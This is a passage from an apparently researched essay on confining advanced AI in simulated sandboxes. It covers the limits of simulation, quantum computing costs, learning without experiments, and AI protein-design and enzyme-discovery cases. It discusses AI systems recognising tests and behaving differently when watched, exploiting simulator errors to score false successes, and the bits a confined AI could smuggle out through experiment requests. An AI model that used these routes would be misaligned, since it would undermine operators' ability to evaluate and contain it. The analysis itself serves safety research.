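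Simulated success rates can also be far off even when they correlate highly with real ones. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time in reality but 50, 70 and 90 per cent in the simulation, the correlation is exactly 1, even though the simulation overestimates each rate by 30 percentage points. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that predicted and real success rates do not always match but describes the rankings as useful for choosing between policies.

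The errors are often optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models on three tasks, and both tended to make the tasks easier than in reality, although each policy had only five real trials per task. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models showed robots completing a task after failing to grasp the object. Its new training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so they exclude any further gap between that simulator and a real robot.

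Predictions also become less reliable in more varied surroundings. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that evaluation with a video model clearly misranked policies across diverse scenes. A conventional simulated benchmark did no better, because nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent on it, although some performed well in reality and others badly. Simulations built to match particular real scenes ranked the policies much more accurately.

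These experiments probably understate the gap for a highly capable AI. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulation. An AI that spends months searching for the most effective way to complete a task will do both. For example, if the simulator sometimes counts a missed grasp as a success, the AI may learn to miss in that way.

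### Whether the AI can tell

An AI that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it, which would make a test misleading. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because it suspects somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing it does will have consequences.

Language models can already recognise many tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it. A model's own remarks don't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a newer version of Claude identified tests more often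 than its predecessor when asked afterwards, but mentioned them less often unprompted.

A more realistic environment removes only some of the clues that the AI is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the environment, such as an oddly empty file system, from suspicion caused by the task. A request to help with something extremely dangerous may look like a test wherever it appears. If the AI would receive the same request in real use, it would be just as suspicious there, so the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

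Operators who confine an AI permanently don't need to predict how it would behave after release, so in most designs they can tell it that its world is simulated. Cannell's simulated worlds are an exception, because they rely on the inhabitants' ignorance. Telling the AI may also improve its work, because if it knows which parts of its world are approximate, it can warn people about designs that depend on them. An AI that believes its world is real has no reason to distinguish the simulator's errors from laws of nature.

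## The objection that physical matter computes things a sandbox discards

A simulated world goes wrong mostly where its designers left something out, and Rudy Rucker doubts that they could ever include enough. In *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality, Part 1*, Rucker (2008) argues against a science fiction idea in which nanomachines grind up the Earth to make computronium, hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. The computronium then runs a virtual Earth. The idea isn't about AI safety, but Rucker's argument also applies to sandboxes, because an AI in a sandbox likewise gives up contact with matter in exchange for computing.

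Rucker claims that every particle already computes as fast as physics permits. In "The Great Awakening", an essay reprinted in his *Collected Essays* (2012), he compares the atoms in a rock to a vast number of balls joined by springs. Such a system behaves chaotically, and he argues that chaotic systems can support universal computation, so even a rock is a universal machine.

Rucker adds a principle of natural unpredictability, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Under this principle, a computer that fully simulates a physical system needs about as many particles and about as much time as the system itself. A smaller computer has to simplify, for example by repeating the same patch of wood grain. A computer made from the whole Earth would have enough particles, but grinding up the planet would destroy the patterns that made it worth simulating. The nanomachines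 could copy every pattern first, down to each blade of grass, but Rucker sees no point in replacing a blade of grass that already does the same computation.

For a sandbox, the argument implies that a simulated flask of chemicals either leaves out detail that a real flask has or takes so much computing power that the real flask would be the better computer. An AI with a laboratory gets the results of the flask's computation using almost no computing power of its own, while a confined AI has to simulate the flask or do without them.

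A commenter under *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* argues that a computer made of *x* particles cannot simulate more than *x* particles in full detail and at full speed. If it could, it could simulate a larger computer, which could simulate a still larger one, and so on, so a fixed amount of matter would provide unlimited computing power. This is a good argument against perfect copies, but it does not apply to a simulation that leaves things out.

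### Rucker's answers to his readers

Many readers replied that a virtual world need not be perfect. One pointed out that if somebody in it examined an object with an electron microscope, the simulator could pick any random arrangement of atoms, because nobody would know the right one. Rucker, in *Fundamental Limits to Virtual Reality, Part 2*, answers that details which look random may have been produced by a very short rule over an enormous number of steps, far more than a desktop computer has room for.

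Other readers suggested simulating only the outer 100 kilometres of the Earth. That shell is about 5 per cent of the planet's volume, so simulating it would take roughly a twentieth of the computation. Rucker calls this a linear speed-up and says that only a logarithmic one would help. When a reader proposed running the simulation very slowly, Rucker replied that the time needed grows exponentially with the detail. If the smallest feature is 1/*N* of the width of the region, he expects one second of simulation to take roughly 10ᴺ steps. A twentyfold reduction would then let *N* rise by only 1.3.

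This estimate is wrong for many ordinary processes. To simulate air in a box with *N* = 100, a program can divide the box into 100³ cells, or a million. Finer cells also need shorter time steps, so the total work grows roughly as *N*⁴. That makes about 10⁸ cell updates, times some constant, whereas Rucker's formula gives 10¹⁰⁰. If the program has to track the joint quantum state of all the cells, the work does grow exponentially, and far faster than he suggests.

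In the first of his two essays, a simulation needs about as much matter and time as the original, while in the second it needs exponentially more. Which claim applies depends on the kind of matter and the kind of computer.

Rucker also conceded one reader's suggestion that subatomic particles might simulate atoms more compactly than atoms do. Another reader observed that artificial grass made of nanomachines would have one advantage over real grass in that people could program it. Rucker called this a key point. He thinks that matter already does as much rich computing as anyone could want, but that nobody knows how to input questions and get answers as output, which he calls the I/O problem.

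### How fast a kilogram could compute

Physics sets an upper limit on the computing that Rucker attributes to matter. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derives it for a one-kilogram computer from a result by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin:

1. A quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest level takes at least πħ/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds.
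2. A system in an equal combination of the energies 0 and 2*E* reaches this limit. The two parts drift out of step at 2*E*/ħ radians a second, and the new state is fully distinguishable from the old one when they are π radians apart, after πħ/2*E* seconds.
3. A logical operation such as turning a 0 into a 1 needs at least one such change. A logic gate with energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second.
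4. Adding up all the gates gives the same formula for the whole computer, with *E* as the total energy. Dividing the energy among more gates makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged.
5. One kilogram has an energy of *mc*², or 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd's figure is vastly higher than the roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second that a large AI chip performs, but it is an upper limit that ordinary matter comes nowhere near. He points out that nearly all the energy in a laptop is locked up in the mass of its particles, leaving only a tiny fraction for logic. The same is true of a rock. Reaching the limit would require turning the whole kilogram into usable energy and keeping complete control of it.

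The molecules in a kilogram of water at room temperature have about 200,000 joules of kinetic energy. By the same formula, that allows about 10³⁹ operations a second, roughly 400 billion times fewer than the ceiling. Rucker is therefore wrong that every particle computes at the maximum rate. His broader point still holds if every jostle of a molecule counts as an operation, because 10³⁹ is far beyond any chip.

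### The cost of describing quantum matter

A classical computer, which works with ordinary bits, has particular trouble simulating quantum systems. The simplest quantum system has two levels, such as an electron's spin, which can point up or down. Two spins have four joint settings, three have eight, and *n* have 2ⁿ. Quantum mechanics allows all the settings to be present at once in different proportions, so an exact description requires a complex number, called an amplitude, for each setting.

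| Two-level systems | Amplitudes | Memory at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 69 gigabytes |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 17.6 terabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes |
| 74 | 1.9 × 10²² | 300 zettabytes |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 3 × 10⁹¹ bytes |

The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no classical computer could hold the last row even with one amplitude on every atom.

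The practical limit for simulating a quantum computer today is about 50 qubits, each of which is a two-level system. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, using 16,384 of the processors in JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. The available memory was still eight times too small, so they stored each amplitude in two bytes, which generally reduces precision. This eightfold saving made room for three more qubits, because each additional qubit doubles the memory needed. According to *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), other general-purpose simulators have not gone beyond 42 qubits.

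Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) repeats a popular comparison, that 300 qubits can in theory store more information than there are particles in the known universe. The comparison refers to the 2³⁰⁰ amplitudes needed to describe the qubits, but measuring the qubits yields only 300 bits and destroys the rest. A classical simulator therefore has to store a huge amount of information that an experimenter with the real system could never read out.

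### How much of this computing anyone wants

Most of the detail in a physical process is irrelevant to the questions people ask about it. Astronomers predict eclipses without tracking the atoms in the Moon, and a simulator can produce a thermometer reading without tracking the molecules in the air. Rucker's principle that nature allows no shortcuts holds for the complete state of a system, which people rarely need to know.

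Imitating a physical process can be a very inefficient way to get the answer it provides. Shor's algorithm lets a quantum computer find the prime factors of a number. De Raedt and colleagues report that the largest product of two primes their general simulator had factored with the original algorithm was 65,531, for which it had to imitate 48 qubits. A person with a pencil can factor that number into 19 × 3,449 by trying the primes in order, because 19 is the eighth prime. A specialised simulator has factored 549,755,813,701 in the same way, but an ordinary laptop can factor it almost instantly by trial division.

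Being able to touch a rock would not make the rock's computing useful to an AI. The AI would have to encode its problem in the positions of the atoms, keep heat from scrambling it and then read the result. Because of this I/O problem, which Rucker himself raises, a sandbox mostly discards computing that nobody could have used. The important exception is when the AI's question is about the matter itself. A flask of chemicals is an excellent computer for finding out what those chemicals will do, and it needs no programming.

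Even for such questions, an approximation is often enough. In many quantum systems, each particle is entangled with only a few others, meaning that their states can't be fully described separately. Programs that use tensor networks can then represent the whole system compactly as a web of small tables. De Raedt and colleagues describe one that calculated a small fraction of the amplitudes for systems of up to 100 qubits. Another method cuts a large circuit into independent pieces and has handled 64 qubits with modest resources, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of connections cut.

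It is hard to tell when an approximation has stopped working. Physicists can test one against exact results for small systems, but for larger systems they may have only approximate methods that disagree with each other. The physicist Arnab Banerjee says that a lot of existing data on magnetic materials is still poorly understood because these methods are limited. An AI with access to the material could measure it to find out which method was right.

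### A quantum computer in the sandbox

Operators could also put a quantum computer in the sandbox. It represents each spin with a qubit instead of storing a list of amplitudes. To simulate a material, it divides time into short slices and, in each slice, applies one operation for every pair of spins that affect each other. A row of 100 spins has 99 neighbouring pairs, so 1,000 slices take 99,000 operations, whereas an exact classical description would need about 10³⁰ amplitudes. Shorter slices give a more accurate result, and the number of operations grows only moderately with the number of spins.

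Efficient quantum simulation covers much of known physics. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, Scott Aaronson cites work by Jordan, Lee and Preskill showing that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate some of the simpler theories of fields and particles, though at the time not yet the kind that describe most forces. Some problems about matter would remain hard, such as finding the lowest-energy state of a complicated quantum system, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. But physical matter often doesn't reach that state either. Molten glass, for example, cools into a disordered solid instead, so a sandbox loses nothing by failing in the same cases.

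Existing quantum computers have begun to do useful simulations. IBM (2026) announced in March that one of its quantum computers had reproduced neutron-scattering measurements of a magnetic crystal, KCuF₃. Physicists already understood this crystal well, which made it a good test of accuracy. The researchers hope to predict the properties of materials that classical methods can't simulate, but have not yet done so.

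IBM made three stronger claims in July 2026. With the company Qedma, it simulated up to 74 qubits of a magnetic system driven by regular pulses. At that scale, several classical methods gave inconsistent answers, even on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, while the quantum results stayed consistent. With Algorithmiq, IBM simulated an irregular material. No classical method had reliably solved this problem across its full range in the eight months after the team published it. The classical methods again gave conflicting answers, so the researchers changed the noise in the quantum hardware and checked that their results held steady.

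In the third experiment, IBM and the University of Chicago ran a circuit of 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. A logical qubit spreads its information over several physical qubits so that the machine can detect or correct errors. The circuit produced samples from a distribution that is hard to calculate, which is a good test of the machine but provides no information about a material.

These are a company's claims about its own products. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reports that IBM has challenged others to prove it wrong. After Google claimed in 2019 that its quantum computer had outrun every classical one, researchers exploited the structure of its circuits to simulate them much faster than Google had expected. Even if today's classical methods fail on 74 qubits, later ones may succeed.

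Longer simulations need much lower error rates. In November 2025, a team led from Harvard demonstrated an error-correcting system with 448 atoms as qubits. In October 2026, Quantinuum (2026) reported that its Helios computer could store a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of checking. Google's Willow chip makes an estimated 772 per million, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. But Helios has 98 physical qubits, and each of its best-protected logical qubits takes 37, so it has room for only two.

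Computing with logical qubits is also harder than storing them. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) gives an error rate of about seven per 100,000 for a simple operation between two logical qubits. At that rate, the simulation of 100 spins, with its 99,000 operations, would have about seven errors. The article also cites one physicist's estimate that known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits, and Quantinuum's projection that about 30,000 physical qubits, some 300 times as many as Helios has, could supply them with an error rate of one in a trillion. Quantinuum plans a fully error-corrected machine by 2029. The quantum computer is therefore a sound answer to Rucker in principle, but for now it would extend what a sandbox can do only in a few special cases.

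### Using matter as a computer on purpose

Engineers can also choose a piece of matter because its natural behaviour does a calculation they want. An analog computer represents quantities as physical magnitudes, such as voltages or angles, and combines them through physical processes. For example, when two currents flow into one wire, the wire carries their sum, whereas a digital chip needs dozens of transistors or more to add two numbers.

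Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), illustrates the difference between digital and analog codes with a forearm used for signalling. In a digital code the arm is either up or down, which conveys one bit. In an analog code each angle can have a different meaning, so the arm can convey more, limited by how finely the observer can distinguish angles. She cites a 1998 analysis by Rahul Sarpeshkar, which found that analog systems can in principle use far less energy and far fewer components than digital ones, but that digital systems tolerate noise much better.

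Noise limits the analog advantage. If random noise blurs a reading, an engineer can average several readings, but halving the error takes four times as many readings. Each extra bit of precision therefore multiplies the work by four, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a million. A digital adder needs only ten more copies of the same small circuit to handle ten extra bits. Analog hardware works best when a rough answer will do, as in recognising a sound.

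In physical reservoir computing, engineers don't design the part that does most of the computing. They might feed a signal into a metal beam as a series of taps and measure the vibration at 20 points. The beam is still vibrating from earlier taps when each new one arrives, so its motion mixes the recent history of the signal in complicated ways. The engineers then train a simple program to weight the 20 measurements so that their sum gives the output they want. A sandbox would have to calculate the beam's motion or use a different method. Moving the real beam takes almost no energy, but the device also needs sensors and converters to turn the motion into numbers, and these can use as much energy as the beam saves.

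In a famous example of unplanned physical computation, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm in 1996 to configure a small corner of a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. He gave the circuit no clock and tested every candidate on the real chip. A few cells in the winning circuit had no path to the output in the circuit diagram, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a fixed value. They probably influenced neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

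A simulator working from the circuit's digital description would have left out these effects, so evolution could not have produced this design in a purely digital sandbox. Losing it would matter little, because a digital circuit with a clock can distinguish two tones by counting how often the signal rises in a millisecond. Thompson's circuit also depended on its particular piece of silicon and worked less well when he moved it to another part of the chip. It saved components but gave up the main advantage of digital design, which is that a program that works on one chip works on all the others.

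### Whether a brain could run on anything else

Chirimuuta argues that brains resemble Thompson's circuit more than they resemble software. Philosophers often call computation medium independent because the same program can run on silicon or, in principle, on gears. She thinks this overlooks the resources required. She calls a system practically medium independent only if people can run a formal description of it on a fundamentally different material with resources they could realistically obtain, and if that description accounts for everything the system is known to do.

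She thinks the brain fails this test because no description meets both conditions. Artificial neural networks run on chips but leave out the brain's chemistry and do not learn as animals do. A description of every relevant molecule might account for all the brain's abilities, but would take far too much computing to run. She supports this with an argument from evolution:

1. Nervous systems use a lot of energy, so evolution strongly favoured cheap ways to process information.
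2. The cheapest way is to use as many as possible of the physical properties that living cells already have.
3. A description can be simple enough to run on another material only if most of the original's physical details don't matter.
4. In a brain that uses most of its details, few of them can be left out, and copying them all in another material costs too much.

She concludes from this that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. She calls a system "human-like" if it has the full range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's methods.

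She cites figures of about 17 watts for a human brain and around 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, over 100,000 times as much. But the two do different work, so the comparison does not show how much energy a computer would need to do what a brain does.

The last step is the weakest, because evolution may have used many properties of cells without making each of them essential to thought. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail they can leave out, and mentions a 2018 study in which a highly simplified model of part of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She adds that researchers have not yet estimated whether a faithful simulation would exceed today's energy supply or need resources on a cosmic scale.

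Even if Chirimuuta is right, a sandbox loses little. Her argument concerns copying a brain, and a computer can often do the same job in a different way. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human without simulating neurotransmitters. Chirimuuta also allows that artificial networks may have an alien form of intelligence. An AI that is already software on digital chips has no living tissue to lose when it moves into a sandbox. Her argument is a more serious problem for plans to run uploaded human minds there. It would also matter if somebody built a powerful AI partly from living cells, because running that AI in a digital sandbox would be impractical.

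### Where the loss is large

How much a sandboxed AI loses depends on what it could have done with physical matter outside the sandbox. The table compares it with an unconfined AI that can build or measure whatever it needs.

| Task | Loss in a sandbox with ordinary computers | Loss if a reliable quantum computer is added |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, software and board games | None, apart from the sandbox's overhead | The same |
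| Airflow, vibrations and analog circuits, at a fixed level of detail | A constant factor, sometimes very large | About the same |
| Copying a brain in molecular detail | Probably a constant factor, but perhaps an unaffordable one | Unknown |
| Long-lasting quantum behaviour with a lot of entanglement | Exponential with known methods | Moderate |

A constant factor means that the computing a simulation needs grows in proportion to the size of the thing simulated. Twice as much air takes about twice as much computing, so faster chips steadily reduce the disadvantage. The factor is probably constant for the brain too, if ordinary approximations are good enough for its chemistry, but a constant factor can still be far too large for the simulation to be practical.

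Better computers hardly reduce an exponential loss. If the available computing doubled every year, exact simulations could handle one more two-level system each year, so going from 50 to 74 would take 24 years. Nobody has proved that the loss must be exponential, and a better classical method might exist, but decades of work have produced fast methods only for special cases. The cases that remain hard include some magnets, superconductors and catalysts. Studying these is a small but valuable part of what people want from an advanced AI, and an unconfined AI could skip the calculation by making a sample and measuring it.

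## What an AI cannot learn without physical experiments

Some measurements supply facts that no calculation could. A faster computer helps when a simulation is slow, but not when two different answers both fit all the stored data. For example, a physicist could solve the equations for silicon perfectly and still not know how well a particular block conducts electricity, because that depends on impurities nobody has measured.

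### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

Suppose a confined AI has designed a drug and needs to know what the liver will do with it. Hypothesis A is that liver enzymes break the drug down into something harmless, and hypothesis B is that they turn it into a poison. The AI has records of thousands of other drugs, but these fit both hypotheses equally well. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions only for an experiment nobody has done, adding the drug to a dish of liver cells. The cells have a 10 per cent chance of dying if A is true and a 90 per cent chance if B is true.

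Probability theory gives a rule for how evidence should change the AI's opinion:

odds of A to B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)

The fraction compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. For the stored records it equals 1, so an AI that considers A three times as likely as B should still think so however long it computes. If someone does the experiment and the cells die, the fraction is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The odds fall from 3 to 1/3, which makes B three times as likely as A.

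A more intelligent AI could still improve its position without the experiment. It might notice that an obscure record contradicts B, in which case the existing data already contained the answer and the AI only needed enough computation to find it. It might also realise that B requires an unlikely coincidence and choose better starting odds. At 3 to 1, however, the drug still has a one in four chance of being a poison. The AI might do better to redesign the drug so that the doubtful enzymes never act on it. People who expect a superintelligence to need few experiments rely heavily on workarounds like this.

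### How little data would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

Critics on internet forums replied that a few images could not reveal the laws of gravity. Many different formulas can fit so few data points. Suppose the apple has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units in the first three frames, at times *t* = 0, 1 and 2. The formula *t*² fits, but so does *t*² + *t*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2), because the extra term is zero at all three times. The first formula predicts 9 units in the next frame and the second predicts 15. Even a long video would not distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's, since their predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part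 in a billion. Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of general relativity, which is more plausible than the claim that it could find out whether the theory was true.

An AI trained on the internet can read about general relativity, so the more important dispute is whether it can build new things without trial and error. Forum users have argued about this mainly over molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build machines by placing individual atoms. Yudkowsky has described a scenario where an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then gets somebody to mix the proteins to form a tiny factory that builds more advanced machines. The AI uses other people's laboratories for manufacturing, but its designs have to work almost immediately.

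One commenter, who runs a nanotechnology company, thought this would take any intelligence years of laboratory work. Simulations of matter have to leave things out to finish in a reasonable time, and he argued that only experiments show which omissions matter for a given material. He said researchers had calculated reaction sequences for placing atoms very precisely, but that the reactions did not work as predicted.

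Even AlphaFold, the obvious candidate for a counterexample, learned from protein structures that experimenters had already measured. Sceptics had considered predicting the shapes of proteins far too difficult to compute, but this DeepMind program does it without simulating every atom. The public collection of measured structures now contains hundreds of thousands of entries, while nobody has a similar collection for the diamond-like parts of nanomachines.

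The best reply to the company's founder was that engineers can choose what to build. They don't have to predict how every material behaves if they can find a few whose behaviour is easy to calculate, and they can add safety margins and backups. A superintelligence might also find patterns in existing data that people have missed. One commenter imagined 10,000 of the best scientists with perfect memories, a billion years to think and a large computing budget, but no relevant experiments. He gave them perhaps a 40 per cent chance of designing working nanotechnology. The founder gave them no chance, and compared their task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back.

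The comparison is too pessimistic, because there is a great deal of stored data about chemistry and none about his fingers. But the 10,000 scientists could check their methods only against existing measurements, so they would have little way to detect an error that first appeared in an unfamiliar material. The founder eventually settled on the narrower claim that an AI might well develop useful approximations, but not in one attempt without new laboratory work. That claim could be true even if a superintelligence needed far fewer experiments than people do.

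To see how far intelligence could reduce the number of experiments needed, suppose that 1,000 explanations are equally likely and each experiment has two possible results. A researcher who tests one explanation at a time needs about 500 experiments on average. One who can always find an experiment that eliminates half of the remaining explanations needs about ten. No researcher, however intelligent, can reliably find the right explanation with fewer, because nine experiments have only 512 possible combinations of results.

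### What designs on a computer are worth

The search for a new antivenom shows which parts of drug discovery an AI could do in a sandbox. Manufacturers usually make scorpion antivenom by injecting horses with venom and collecting the antibodies. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had designed small proteins meant to attach to scorpion toxins, in a project with the investment research firm Citrini. Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó un* (2026) reports that Citrini called the result an antidote in a viral account, and that specialists disagreed.

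| Question | Source of the answer | Result in the scorpion project |
|---|---|---|
| Which proteins might attach to the toxins? | Computation, starting from earlier measurements | 318,484 designs, from which Claude and the team chose 211 |
| Do they attach? | Measurement | 17 of the 211 passed |
| Do they stop the toxin from harming cells or animals? | Measurement | Unknown |
| Are they safe, and do they last long enough in the body? | Measurement | Unknown |

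The design work took 64 hours. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins. To pass, a protein had to bind strongly enough to its target, give similar results in both laboratories and not bind to an unrelated human protein, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, akrep zehrine karşı 318 bin protein tasarladı*. Of 60 proteins aimed at a single toxin, 11 passed. Only six of the other 151 passed, and none of the proteins meant for several toxins passed on more than one.

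The two best proteins attach to a Mexican scorpion's toxin near the spot where a known antibody attaches. That antibody neutralises the toxin in mice, which makes it more likely that the proteins would too, but nobody has tested them in cells or animals. Nor has anyone tested them against real venom, since the laboratories used manufactured toxins. Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, a professor of antibody technology at the Technical University of Denmark, said that finding something that attaches to a toxin is relatively easy and that turning it into a medicine is the hard part.

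In a January 2025 study of snake toxins, a team that included the Nobel laureate David Baker screened several hundred thousand candidate proteins by computer and synthesised the most promising. Chemistry World's *Designer proteins to treat deadly snake bites could save thousands of lives* reports that they injected mice with a cobra toxin and gave them the designed proteins up to 30 minutes later. RMF24's *Zaprojektowane przez AI białka neutralizują jad węży* reports that between 80 and 100 per cent of the mice survived, depending on the dose, the toxin and the protein. The proteins did not yet protect against whole venom, which contains many toxins. Small designed proteins also usually stay in the body for hours rather than months, so the body might remove them before they have bound the toxin.

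The largest recent test of Claude's protein designs had a higher success rate, but it also measured only whether the designs attached to their targets. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (26.8 per cent) did, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The rate was 35.1 per cent when one of the two models, an early version of Mythos, worked on a single target at a time.

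None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a protein that binds the sugar maltose, met the criteria. If each had had a 26.8 per cent chance, the probability of 90 failures would be 0.732⁹⁰, less than one in a trillion. Something about that target must have made the method fail, and Claude's computed scores did little to predict this. If designs had independent chances of 26.8 per cent, a developer who tested ten would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that attached, but the developer can't know beforehand whether a target is like most of the others or like the maltose protein.

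These figures probably reflect the state of protein design more than Claude's reasoning ability. Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude ran specialist programs that protein designers already use, following a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to conduct such a project. The programs and the prompt could both go into a sandbox. The study did not compare Claude with human experts who had the same tools and budget, and Claude had access to the results of four of the six earlier design competitions used as benchmarks.

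Horsman estimates that the multi-target part of the study used 12,500 hours of computing on H100 GPUs, and that the laboratory tests probably cost more than $100,000. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, the computing cost $37,500. Even if computing were free, an AI company would still have to pay most of the total cost, and these tests were only the earliest and cheapest kind in drug development.

### An enzyme system in a database

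Some discoveries need no new measurements because the evidence is already in existing data. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in public DNA databases. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that the company asked roughly 950 Claude agents to look for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and picked out 20 promising systems.

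In one of them, found mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for the enzyme sits beside a gene for a protein of unknown function and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search software sorts sequences by features its designers chose beforehand, so it misses other anomalies. They say the session transcripts show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

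Parts of the system were already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described one such enzyme and the non-coding DNA beside it. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and connect them with the unknown protein.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen has cast doubt on this. He says his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

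If any of the group's findings reached the model that ran the search, the case is weaker evidence that an AI can make such a discovery alone. The transcripts don't show whether this happened, because they record what the agents did but not everything that influenced the model.

The case is better evidence about what an AI could do in a sandbox. Regardless of who noticed ART first, the clues were in a database that operators could have copied into a sandbox, and the search needed no laboratory. People had already collected the DNA from nature, so the AI was using a very large set of earlier observations.

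Those observations did not show what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the repeated DNA produces a set of distinct short RNAs. The enzyme may use these RNAs, or they may do something unrelated, and the DNA sequence is consistent with both. Researchers still have to test whether the enzyme is active and whether it uses the RNAs, and find out how the virus benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the preliminary finding might lead to a new way of editing genes. A similar arrangement of DNA is weak evidence for that, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), which the company revised in late October, still describes the function as unknown.

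### Experiments by request

Operators could keep the AI in its sandbox and run experiments for it. The AI would request an experiment, people would decide whether to run it, and the AI would receive any results as data. Armstrong's drug search, in which people test the AI's thousand best compounds, is a single round of this process.

Repeated rounds of testing would give the AI back much of what it loses by being confined. In the liver example, one dish of cells reversed the odds. But the AI would learn more slowly than one with its own laboratory. If making and testing a batch of proteins takes three weeks, it gets about 17 rounds a year no matter how fast it thinks, so each batch has to be large and varied. It would also learn only what people record. A technician who reports how strongly a protein attached may not mention that the solution turned cloudy, which could have been more useful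 to know.

Requests for experiments also let the AI send more information out of the sandbox. Choosing one of the 20 standard amino acids conveys about 4.3 bits, so an order for 211 proteins, each 100 amino acids long, can carry about 91,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Yampolskiy's strict oracle, limited to twenty yes-or-no answers, could send 20 bits. The protein order may also lead people to make something dangerous.

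The operators can narrow the channel by having the AI choose from a list. A choice among 1,000 well-understood compounds conveys about 10 bits, and people can check every compound in advance, but the AI can't learn anything directly about compounds that aren't on the list. The operators can also limit the results they send back. A pass or fail for each of the 211 proteins is only 211 bits. Complete measurements would help the AI work out why a design failed, but they might also reveal a good deal about the laboratory.

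Laboratories can do this work with little contact with the AI. In the August study, they received the protein sequences without being told which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. This prevents the AI's confidence from influencing the measurements and gives the AI fewer chances to influence the technicians.

Some confinement designs cannot accommodate such requests as easily. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the operator leaves. It would have no incentive to request an experiment whose results arrived later, unless the operator rewarded the request itself. If its objective included later results, that objective would depend on events outside the room, which the design is meant to prevent.

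An autonomous laboratory would remove much of the delay, because software would choose the experiments, robots would carry them out and the results would guide the next choice. Parts of this already exist. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier agents that planned and executed chemical syntheses. In the August study, Claude ran much of the design process, while automated equipment and human operators made and measured the proteins, IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions* reports. People carry out all the experiments in Anthropic's biology laboratory, but Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment with suitable safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

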